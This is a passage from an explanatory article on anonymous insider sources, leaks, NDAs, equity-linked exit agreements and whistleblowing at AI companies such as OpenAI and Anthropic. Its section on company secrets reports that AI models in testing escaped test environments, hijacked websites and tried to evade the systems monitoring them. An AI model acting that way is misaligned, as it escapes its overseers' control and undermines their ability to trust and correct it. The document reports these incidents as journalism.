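# Anonymous insider sources and leaks in reporting on AI companies

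## Insiders, secrets and the terms of anonymous reporting

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, publish only part of what they know about their products and their own affairs. Much of the rest reaches the public through insiders, meaning current or former employees, contractors, directors, investors or advisers who have non-public knowledge of a company. They talk to reporters on condition that they not be named, and some pass on internal messages and memos. Political reporters in Washington developed most of the conventions for this decades ago, and AI reporters have adopted them nearly unchanged in a much younger industry whose people tend to know one another.

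*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 29 September 2026, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was close to $70 billion, citing "sources familiar with the financials". Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion. The figures differed because of accounting. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. According to unnamed sources, the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue because investors wanted a figure comparable to Anthropic's. AI stocks fell on the lower figure (Wheatley, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*,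 2026).

The correction was no better sourced than the scoop. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, cited one unnamed person who said OpenAI had told investors the lower number after signalling a higher one. If that is right, the first sources probably reported honestly what investors had heard, but the figure that reached readers was still $20 billion too high.

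### Who the insiders are

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) supports AI workers with concerns about their employers. Its *Anonymous Sources* catalogues what kinds of people the unnamed sources in news stories were, drawing on 30 cases from March 2025 to February 2026. AIWI picked the cases itself, so the catalogue is a better guide to which kinds of people talk to reporters than to how common each kind is.

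Some insider sources held jobs far below the executive level. More than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told Business Insider about requests for child sexual abuse material they had seen in users' conversations with its chatbot, Grok. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing process, including a tester of its o3 model, told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days. According to AIWI, a single Meta employee was the insider behind a Reuters story on a 200-page internal policy that allowed chatbots to engage children in "sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and revised it.

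Executives and directors also talk to reporters anonymously. *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported* (Willison, 2023) examines a New York Times article on the events behind the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Three people who had been on a video call between executives and the remaining directors described it to the newspaper. Two people with knowledge of the board's deliberations supplied much of the rest. The board had six members, including Altman, so only a small group could have known about its deliberations.

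For stories about money, the possible sources also include investors and the lawyers and bankers who prepare a share sale. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relied on one unnamed person, after OpenAI had given the figure to its investors. Reuters described the contents of Anthropic's share prospectus on 28 September 2026. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), is dated 26 October, and its cover lists two outside law firms, Anthropic's own lawyers and several banks, including Goldman Sachs. Many people must have handled drafts by the time someone showed Reuters the earlier copy.

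Government customers also know company secrets. Six people, including senior Pentagon officials, were the sources for reports in early 2026 of a clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models.

Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous behaviour, are the newest group. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work in a secure environment at the company, with provision for discussions with employees. The protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Evaluators working under these terms may learn as much as many employees do, and they have an agreed way to make some of it public, which employees normally do not.

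### What the companies keep secret

Technical designs are the most valuable secrets because a rival could directly use details such as how large a model is, what data went into it, and which training methods worked or wasted months. Training results are sensitive for a different reason, since companies announce the models that succeed and have little cause to discuss the others. In 2025, unnamed Meta engineers disclosed that a large model called Llama 4 Behemoth was not ready and that nobody could say when it would be. The same reporting included an allegation that Meta had submitted a specially optimised, unreleased version of a model to a benchmark that ranks models.

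Safety tests are a harder case, because the companies publish some of the results. Mills (2026), in an earlier *Scoop* of 26 September, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had escaped test environments, hijacked websites and tried to get round the systems monitoring them. Many incidents had not become public. The same sources gave context that makes the number less startling. Some incidents happened in "red-teaming", where testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and most had caused no known harm outside the company. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, or more.

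Anthropic had already published that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, it would take about 670,000 runs to produce 10,000 attempts, and attempts should be less frequent in ordinary use. Without the number and type of runs, a reader can't tell whether "tens of thousands" means that models misbehave often or that companies test them a lot. OpenAI told Axios on the record that it had paused training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

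A company can keep its finances private, except for what it tells investors, until it goes public, as Anthropic has now done before OpenAI. Internal disputes have no set date for disclosure. Four people told WIRED in late 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, and at least two researchers had quit. Company filings and test reports would not have revealed this.

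Companies have ordinary reasons for much of this secrecy. An unfinished evaluation can mislead, and a precise account of how a model evaded its safeguards may help someone make it happen again. But outsiders can't tell an embarrassing result from a dangerous one while both are kept secret.

### A small and overlapping network

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the number from the company's registration filing. The figure for OpenAI is older and less certain. Two unnamed people told the Financial Times that the company had 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, which Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) relied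 on the same Financial Times report, so all three outlets' figures come from the same two people. The totals for both companies include sales and product staff, and far fewer people know how an unreleased model did in testing.

They also change employers often, mostly moving among the same few companies. Anthropic was founded by a group that had left OpenAI. In the New York Times article that Willison examined, three people said some of the group had first gone to OpenAI's board to try to push Altman out. Anthropic's spokeswoman, speaking under her own name, said only that the founders had negotiated their exit on "mutually agreeable terms". Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in May 2024. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed that August and left about six months later for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief.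 By February 2026, half of xAI's founding team had left. The evaluators have ties to these companies too. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI.

Funders have had equally close ties to AI companies. In 2017 the funder Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky was then sharing a house with Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who is now Anthropic's chief executive, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this at the time.

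Some reporters socialize with the people they cover, and can have close professional ties to them too. Alex Heath covered technology for The Verge, The Information and Business Insider before starting the newsletter Sources in 2025. He lists Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI among the companies where his subscribers work.

This closeness helps reporters because news travels fast and someone at one company can often confirm what happened at another. It also makes sources harder to rely on, since two people at different companies may have heard the same story at the same dinner, and a former colleague may now work for a competitor. The number of former employees may also soon grow. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many of the company's staff were about to become millionaires, if not billionaires.

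### Four things people call leaks

A leak in the strict sense is non-public information that someone passes to a reporter or the public without the company's permission. The xAI annotation workers' accounts are a likely example.

An authorised leak looks much the same in print, but the company or its leaders have approved it. Bulldog Reporter, a public-relations trade publication, describes press officers who give out news anonymously ahead of an announcement or to see how people react to a plan the company can still disown. The Associated Press complains of a more routine version, in which paid spokespeople find it inconvenient to have their names attached even to official information, and contrasts them with whistleblowers who could lose their jobs or, in some countries, their freedom.

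Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger, and the law usually protects it only when it goes through certain channels, such as a complaint to a regulator. AIWI uses the word more broadly to include anonymous disclosures to the press, the main route in most of its cases. The distinction matters to insiders because an engineer who reports to a regulator may have legal protection that they would lack if they sent the same facts to a newspaper.

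Material can also become public by accident, without a source, when somebody leaves a file on an unsecured server or gives a document the wrong sharing setting and a stranger finds it. AI systems can now expose material without a careless employee. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a disclosure was authorized. "Sources familiar with the financials" could describe an investor breaking a confidence or an executive following instructions. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares when the $70 billion story ran, and a number that compared well with Anthropic's would have been in its interest. That is a possible motive, but it is not evidence that the company approved the disclosure.

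### The terms of a conversation

Reporters and sources have a shorthand for what may be printed and how. A journalism textbook from Oxford University Press recognises four levels.

When a source speaks on the record, a journalist may publish and quote everything they say, with their name and title. PRNEWS, another public-relations publication, warns its readers that most journalists assume a conversation is on the record unless someone sets other terms. When OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said on the record that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal first reported the delay.

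When a source speaks on background, a reporter may publish the information but identify the source only by a general description. The textbook also calls this "not for attribution" and allows direct quotation. NBCU Academy's *On the Record, Off the Record Explained by Chuck Todd* treats the conditions, including the wording of the description, as something to negotiate with each source. "A safety researcher at OpenAI" tells readers far more about the source than "a person close to the company", but it also gives the employer more help in identifying them.

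The Christian Science Monitor's *Ground rules of the interviewing game*, from 1985, called deep background the "most enigmatic" category: the reporter may not quote the source and must use the material on the reporter's own authority, perhaps with a phrase like "it has been learned that". Time credited Henry Kissinger with pioneering it. According to Bulldog Reporter, "sources said" marks a deep-background story, and such stories are now rare. The phrase can't be a reliable test, since it appears throughout the Axios report on safety incidents, where it may just be shorthand. The October revenue story uses "Axios has learned", which resembles "it has been learned that" but doesn't show what the reporter had agreed to either.

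In most newsrooms, "off the record" means that the reporter may not publish what was said based on that conversation alone. The reporter and source should separately agree on whether the reporter may seek the same information from someone else. This is the term newcomers are most likely to misunderstand. PRNEWS applies it to people who "wish to remain anonymous, but provide useful information", though the textbook term for that is background. If an engineer says "off the record" to mean "don't use my name", the reporter may think the engineer doesn't want the information published at all.

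An explainer from Santa Clara University advises sources to protect themselves by agreeing on the terms before they say anything. It gives the example of Anthony Scaramucci, who called a New Yorker reporter in 2017, when he was the incoming White House communications director. He hadn't set any terms, and the magazine published his tirade.

### What the reader cannot do

These agreements bind only the reporter and the source. Readers cannot ask an unnamed person how they know something or what they stand to gain. A named source also puts their reputation at risk. The Associated Press would prefer to attribute everything to people "who could be held accountable for the accuracy of their information", but only the reporter can hold an unnamed source accountable.

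The reporter knows who the source is and, as Willison points out, the editor usually does too, so they can question the source and look for a second person or a document to confirm the account. Readers rely on this work but mostly don't see it. In September 2026, the useful question was whether the $70 billion included the cloud providers' share. An informed source could have answered it in a sentence, but readers had no way to ask.

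The company also has difficulty responding. It has to answer a person it can't identify, about events it may have promised others to keep confidential. Often it could rebut the account convincingly only by publishing more of what it wanted to keep secret.

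## How contracts, equity and career risk keep employees silent

New employees at AI companies sign confidentiality agreements, as do employees at almost any technology company. Some sign further agreements when they leave. Few outsiders knew the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024, partly because people who signed them also agreed not to mention them.

### What the agreements forbid

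A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract not to reveal confidential information. It usually covers customer terms and internal messages as well as technical secrets, and it still applies after the job ends. An engineer under an NDA may publicly call the company reckless, but can't describe the unpublished test that led them to think so. The company will probably fire an employee who breaks the agreement, and can also sue for damages or ask a court to order them to stop.

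A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise the company, even using public facts, so a former employee could break one by agreeing aloud with a critical newspaper editorial. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, faced this kind of restriction after publishing a memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the company used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book. On stage in London with the writer Cory Doctorow, she later mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation turned towards Facebook. Louise Haigh, a British member of Parliament, told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta said she had signed voluntarily when she left in 2017 and had not had to pay anything so far.

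Some agreements also forbid signers from revealing that the agreement exists. Outsiders can't tell a former employee who has no complaints from one who has promised not to voice them, and current employees can't find out what terms they will face when they leave. It is often unclear how far a court would enforce these clauses, as IT Brew (2024) noted of non-disparagement terms, but employees have to decide whether to speak long before a court rules.

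### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned along with Jan Leike, his co-leader on the safety team. Leike's first public message was "I resigned." Several days later he added that he thought the company had drifted from its focus on safety. Other former employees said nothing, and outsiders speculated about why.

Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Vox, 17 May 2024) that she had seen OpenAI’s exit agreement. It barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and later broke it, could lose all of their vested equity, meaning the shares or similar units they had already earned.

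The equity clause made the agreement unusual. Companies commonly pay departing employees for a promise of silence, for example with severance. OpenAI instead offered to let people keep their vested equity, which employees tend to regard as pay they have already received. At a start-up, equity can be worth far more than salary. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

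Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, had refused to sign. He had quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that is generally at least as capable as people. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo confirmed publicly that he had given up a large sum to leave without signing. He could not have confirmed this if he had signed.

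OpenAI then told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." So Kokotajlo had apparently not lost the money, though he'd had good reason to think he would.

Altman apologised on 18 May. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later Vox published a second story by Piper. The story drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reproduced several of them.

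The incorporation papers of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity said that former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. A general release ordinarily means giving up legal claims against a former employer, so a new recruit who read the papers would have had little reason to worry. But the release that OpenAI gave departing employees came with the lifelong non-disparagement and secrecy terms. The papers also let the company reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and choose who could take part in share sales.

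Former employees didn't always get the 60 days. In two cases Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days. One person asked for another week to go through them, and an OpenAI representative refused. Another, who wanted two more weeks, got an email warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". The representative added that the company was "just doing things by the book". Seven days is very little time to find a lawyer, let alone one who understands equity in a company with OpenAI's unusual structure.

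Altman had signed the incorporation papers on 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. In an internal message, also leaked to Vox, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and said the team had caught it about a month earlier.

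Altman's signature shows that he approved the papers, but it doesn't settle whether he knew about the clause, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the papers without his knowledge. The dispute resurfaced the following year, when 12 former employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman in a declaration of lying to staff about what he knew. It is harder to believe that Kwon and Lightcap didn't know, because they signed documents that put these terms directly to departing staff.

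OpenAI reversed itself within a week of the first story. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". On 23 May it wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested units. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. The exception for mutual clauses probably matters most for senior people, who are more likely to have negotiated their own terms and to know the most. OpenAI did not say in its statement how many former employees the exception covered.

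### Who gets to sell

Besides threatening to cancel equity, OpenAI warned one former employee that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI changed its approach and put this warning in new documents after he refused to sign and hired a lawyer.

A tender offer is a company-approved sale in which employees of a private company can turn equity into cash. Google employees can sell vested shares on the stock market whenever the company's trading rules allow, but holders of OpenAI units had to wait for a tender offer. If OpenAI excluded them, they could own millions of dollars on paper without being able to spend any of it. As Piper pointed out, OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. A spokesperson told her only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price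 "regardless of where they work", which did not address whether the company could exclude someone from a sale.

Former employees were already at a disadvantage in these sales. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least two tender offers they could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Their rounds also typically came months later. According to Fortune (2024), earlier rules penalised people who had gone to work for competitors, so a researcher who left OpenAI for another leading AI company, the most natural career move, could find it harder to sell their equity.

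Later that month OpenAI dropped most of this. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former employees would face the same sales limit. Best of AI's summary of the CNBC story adds that OpenAI gave up a provision that let it force people to sell back their shares at "fair market value", and stopped excluding competitors' employees. Current staff would still come first if employees wanted to sell more than buyers would take. By December, Fortune was noting that the new rules might let Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark sell any OpenAI shares they still had.

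Even an unlikely threat to employees' equity can deter them from speaking. Suppose a safety researcher has $3 million of vested equity and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing it by criticising the company. The expected cost of speaking is 0.10 × $3 million, or $300,000, not counting the loss of the job. At a 1% chance, it is $30,000. Both figures probably understate the deterrent, because the equity would be most of what many people own, and a small risk of losing nearly everything deters people more than a certain loss of the same expected amount. The researcher would get no money for speaking, and the benefit, if any, would go mostly to strangers.

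A real employee would have had trouble estimating the risk of losing vested equity. If OpenAI is right that it never cancelled any, the historical rate was zero. But people who had signed the agreement couldn't discuss it, so their colleagues had no easy way to learn this, and the threat could deter them even if OpenAI never carried it out.

### Anthropic's statement and the "Right to Warn" letter

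After OpenAI's reversal, people asked about its rivals. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on LessWrong, a web forum that many AI safety researchers read. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had begun removing those terms in June. McCandlish conceded that some of the agreements had been unclear about whether signers could disclose them, but said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns.

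Anthropic's terms were milder, but they had been the default at a company whose founders had left OpenAI. The promise not to enforce them was also limited to safety, so a former employee who thought Anthropic was misleading its customers would have had to work out whether that counted as a safety issue.

By then a group of insiders had publicly objected to the contracts in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, 12 days after OpenAI wrote to its former staff. Its 13 signatories were 11 current or former OpenAI employees and two current or former Google DeepMind employees, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic (Dataconomy, 2024). SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024) reported that the well-known AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell had endorsed the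 letter. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI.

The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much because those laws cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that bar criticism about risks, and not to punish employees for such criticism by interfering with their vested benefits. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and a culture in which staff could criticise openly while protecting trade secrets. Their most contentious demand was that companies should not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Companies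 would find it hard to agree to this in advance, because the employee would decide whether those channels had failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the charges accompanying the letter thin. In a newspaper interview Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer acknowledged that the agreements might explain the lack of detail. OpenAI had released former employees from their obligation not to criticise it, but not from confidentiality, so they could now say that the company was careless but often still couldn't give the evidence. That is a fair defence of the signatories, although people with little to reveal could also use it.

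### The terms in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's continuing share sales have become very large. Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 sale was open to current and former employees with at least two years at the company. According to a tally by the investment platform Allocations, more than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion of shares that October, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. In August 2026, employees sold about $7 billion more. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, cited two unnamed people as saying that OpenAI had bought these shares itself instead of bringing in outside investors as it used to.

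A former employee who has sold $30 million of shares has much less to fear from the next set of tender rules than someone who hasn't reached two years' service or is waiting for a higher price. OpenAI's equal treatment of former employees is a company policy, which it could presumably change again.

Anthropic has arranged fewer share sales. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) dates its first buyback to May 2025 and another sale to early 2026. In the second, employees sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors were reportedly ready to buy, possibly because they expected to do better after a stock market listing. Anthropic has since listed, and in late November *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a $1 trillion public company. Google's and Meta's shares have traded publicly for years. xAI became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, and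 SpaceX was trading on the Nasdaq by mid-June.

Of the five companies, only OpenAI still controls the main way for its employees to sell their shares. New listings usually come with a lock-up, which bars insiders from selling for some months, but it applies to loyal employees and critics alike. A private company with discretion over a tender offer, however, can exclude particular people. SpaceX, like OpenAI, claimed this discretion. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX's terms let it bar people from its share sales for breaking company policies or for "an act of dishonesty" against the company.

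Employees normally forfeit unvested shares when they leave, even if the company has gone public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI researching pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He posted a letter of warning that drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Mills reported that Coxon had given up his equity to leave. Someone who quits quietly also loses unvested shares, so this alone doesn't show that Anthropic penalised him for speaking. But the prospect of losing equity is a reason an employee with doubts might wait another year before acting on them.

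Some companies now publish policies for employees raising concerns internally. OpenAI released its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements and a separate complaint that its NDAs discouraged staff from going to regulators, which the company denied. Transformer found the policy general and short on specific protections, and noted that reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy in late 2025. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would do the same.

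Standard agreements are only part of what binds people. Companies also settle disputes and senior departures with individual agreements that they rarely publish, and outsiders don't know how many of these include a promise to stay silent.

### Losing the job, and the next one

Most OpenAI staff work at will, as is usual in the United States, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. OpenAI engineers on H-1B work visas generally have 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. Researchers who want to keep building the most capable models have few other places to apply, and executives at those companies may reasonably wonder whether someone who exposed one employer's secrets would expose theirs too.

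Contracts can further limit where employees can work next. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete clauses to stop some UK staff from joining rivals for up to a year, while continuing to pay them. California, where most of the other companies are based, generally does not enforce such clauses.

Well-known researchers seem less likely to become unemployable than people sometimes suggest. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of publicly criticising OpenAI, but he was a prominent scientist who voiced a general concern and disclosed no confidential documents. A contractor who labels data, or a junior engineer who passed a memo to a reporter, could not expect rival companies to compete for them.

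An employee also can't easily tell whether a colleague lost a job for speaking up. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblower protection, argue that retaliation in a case like this is almost impossible to prove and that the remaining staff draw their own conclusions. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate and the dismissal was justified, it may have frightened other employees.

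### The companies' case

AI companies have good reasons to insist on confidentiality. Rivals could use their technical designs, and details of a company's security systems could help someone steal the model. Executives also worry, as Transformer acknowledged, that broad protection would give staff "carte blanche" to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. An employee may leak a document in the sincere but mistaken belief that it reveals a danger, and the company can't make it secret again. Confidentiality may also help safety, because researchers may be less willing to write down a worrying result if they expect to read it in a newspaper.

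Even the "Right to Warn" signatories accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets. They disagree with the companies about how broad NDAs should be and what should happen when an internal complaint produces no result.

None of this justifies a non-disparagement agreement, because an NDA already covers the secrets. The usual defence is that it is a fair trade where a departing employee takes extra money and both sides agree not to attack each other. That is reasonable when the employee can turn the money down and keep what they have earned. OpenAI's exit agreement did not meet that condition, and the company didn't try to defend the terms when they became public.

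### How much silence this causes

There is little data on the size of the chilling effect. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases and from people who eventually spoke, who were presumably the least deterred by the restraints. Piper reported that most former OpenAI employees gave in and signed, but it is unclear how many of them had anything critical to say. Asking current staff can also be difficult. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that included asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

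OpenAI's release of former staff from their non-disparagement clauses in May 2024 came close to being a natural experiment. If the clauses had been the main thing keeping people silent, removing them should have led to a burst of criticism. The "Right to Warn" letter followed within two weeks, but only five former OpenAI employees signed it by name, and one of them, Kokotajlo, had never signed the exit agreement. Most former employees may have had no serious complaint, or their NDAs, unsold equity and hopes of another job in the industry may have been enough to keep them quiet.

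Employees have since become more willing to take public positions. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) described staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joining public campaigns to influence AI policy. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the three feared their dismissal had chilled open disagreement at the company, while OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Joining a campaign for regulation is much safer than telling a reporter about a failed test, because it requires no confidential information and employees can do it alongside colleagues.

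## How reporters find insiders and gain their trust

A reporter who wants to know why an AI model is late first has to find out who was building it, and much of that information is public. Researchers sign their papers, and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 credited hundreds of people by the part of the project they worked on. LinkedIn shows job titles, employment dates and who has just left. If three people resign from one team in a month, it may only mean that a rival hired three friends, but the reporter can call them and ask why they left.

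Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI, described her system in *‘Every Reporter has an AI Story to Tell’* (2025), an interview with the Global Investigative Journalism Network. She relies on LinkedIn, the encrypted messaging app Signal, and spreadsheets. For each investigation she sets up a Google Sheet that lists every source, whether she has contacted them, whether they have replied and whether the interview is finished. She adds her notes and sometimes the terms they agreed on. A reporter can also use such a sheet to spot gaps in sourcing, for example when a story about a failed training run has five sources in the policy team and none who trained the model. But if a company's leak investigators obtained the sheet, they could see who had talked to the reporter.

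Reporters who look for sources only in staff lists or the author lists of papers will miss contractors such as Mophat Okinyi, whom Hao interviewed. Okinyi had worked in Kenya for Sama, an outsourcing firm that OpenAI hired to help build a filter for harmful text. At one point, he had a quota of 15,000 pieces of content a month, according to Hendrix (2025) in *Decolonizing the Future*.

### From a first message to a named quotation

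Reporters usually make first contact through an insider's personal account, because employers can read work email and chat. Many of WIRED's stories carry a notice asking employees to get in touch from a phone or computer that doesn't belong to their company. Heath is less formal, and the About page of his newsletter, Sources, lists one ordinary email address for advertisers and anyone else. An open invitation may bring in sources the reporter would never have found, but it also attracts people who want to air a grievance or damage a rival. Reporters have to write first to insiders who don't come forward, and Hao advises them never to assume that someone will refuse, because they can't get a reply without asking.

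The first conversation is often off the record. This lets a nervous engineer find out whether the reporter understands the subject, and the reporter find out whether the engineer knows anything, before either commits to much. They agree on the terms before they talk. Writing those terms down, as Hao does, matters more as the project grows, because a reporter with dozens of sources can't rely on remembering a year later which of them agreed to what.

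Reporters then go back to their sources, sometimes for months. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent 18 months investigating Altman and OpenAI for their April 2026 article in The New Yorker. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow recalled that people were very reluctant to go on the record at first. By the end, many were speaking openly. Sue Yoon, a former board member, said on the record that Altman could believe his own shifting sales pitches to the point of "fecklessness".

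To get a quote on the record, reporters usually go back to a source with one or two sentences from an earlier conversation and ask to attribute them by name, rather than asking to put everything on the record. The rest stays on background. A source may agree more readily after learning that others have gone on the record or that the reporter already has the documents. Farrow and Marantz obtained more than 200 pages of documents, and their article drew on the memos Sutskever had compiled about Altman before the firing. Copies of those memos had circulated in Silicon Valley, but even people who passed them on avoided discussing them.

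It is hard to say how much of the change Farrow and Marantz caused. OpenAI was preparing to go public during those months, and some investors who had helped Altman return in 2023 had become less sure of him. The same people might have become more willing to be quoted no matter which reporter called.

Farrow blamed people's silence on "a lot of cowardice". He had reported on national security whistleblowers who risked prosecution and on traumatised victims of sexual crimes, and he thought that well-known, well-connected people in AI risked very little by comparison. That criticism seems fair to a prominent investor, but less so to an engineer whose visa depends on the job.

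One of the most productive questions a reporter can ask is who else was in the room. In WNYC Studios' radio interview *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow, one of the two reporters interviewed, described a meeting from when Dario and Daniela Amodei still worked at OpenAI. By his account, Altman accused the siblings of working against him and said he had heard this from another executive. They called in that executive, who denied saying it, and Altman then denied having attributed it to the executive. At least four people were present, so a reporter who hears the story from one of them can ask at least three others. If the first source is one of the Amodeis, the other executive's account would be stronger corroboration than the second sibling's, because the Amodeis now run Anthropic, a competitor.

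### Former employees

Former employees are often easier to reach than current ones. They announce their departures, they no longer use a company laptop, and they have no manager to notice a long phone call. They may also have had time to decide what they think of the company. OpenAI's old exit agreement removed much of this advantage, and NDAs still limit what former employees can properly disclose.

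Former employees lose access to internal messages, test results and unreleased models on the day they leave. AI companies now release models every few months, so someone who left in the spring may know nothing first-hand about a model that goes wrong in the autumn. What they say about it probably comes from former colleagues. A careful reporter asks when the source left and how they learned each thing they describe.

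Former insiders' knowledge of the past doesn't go out of date the way their knowledge of current work does, although memories fade. A former director is still among the best sources on what the OpenAI board discussed in November 2023. Former employees are particularly valuable for books and long investigations, but a reporter who wants to know about next week's release needs someone who still works at the company.

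### Long investigations and daily scoops

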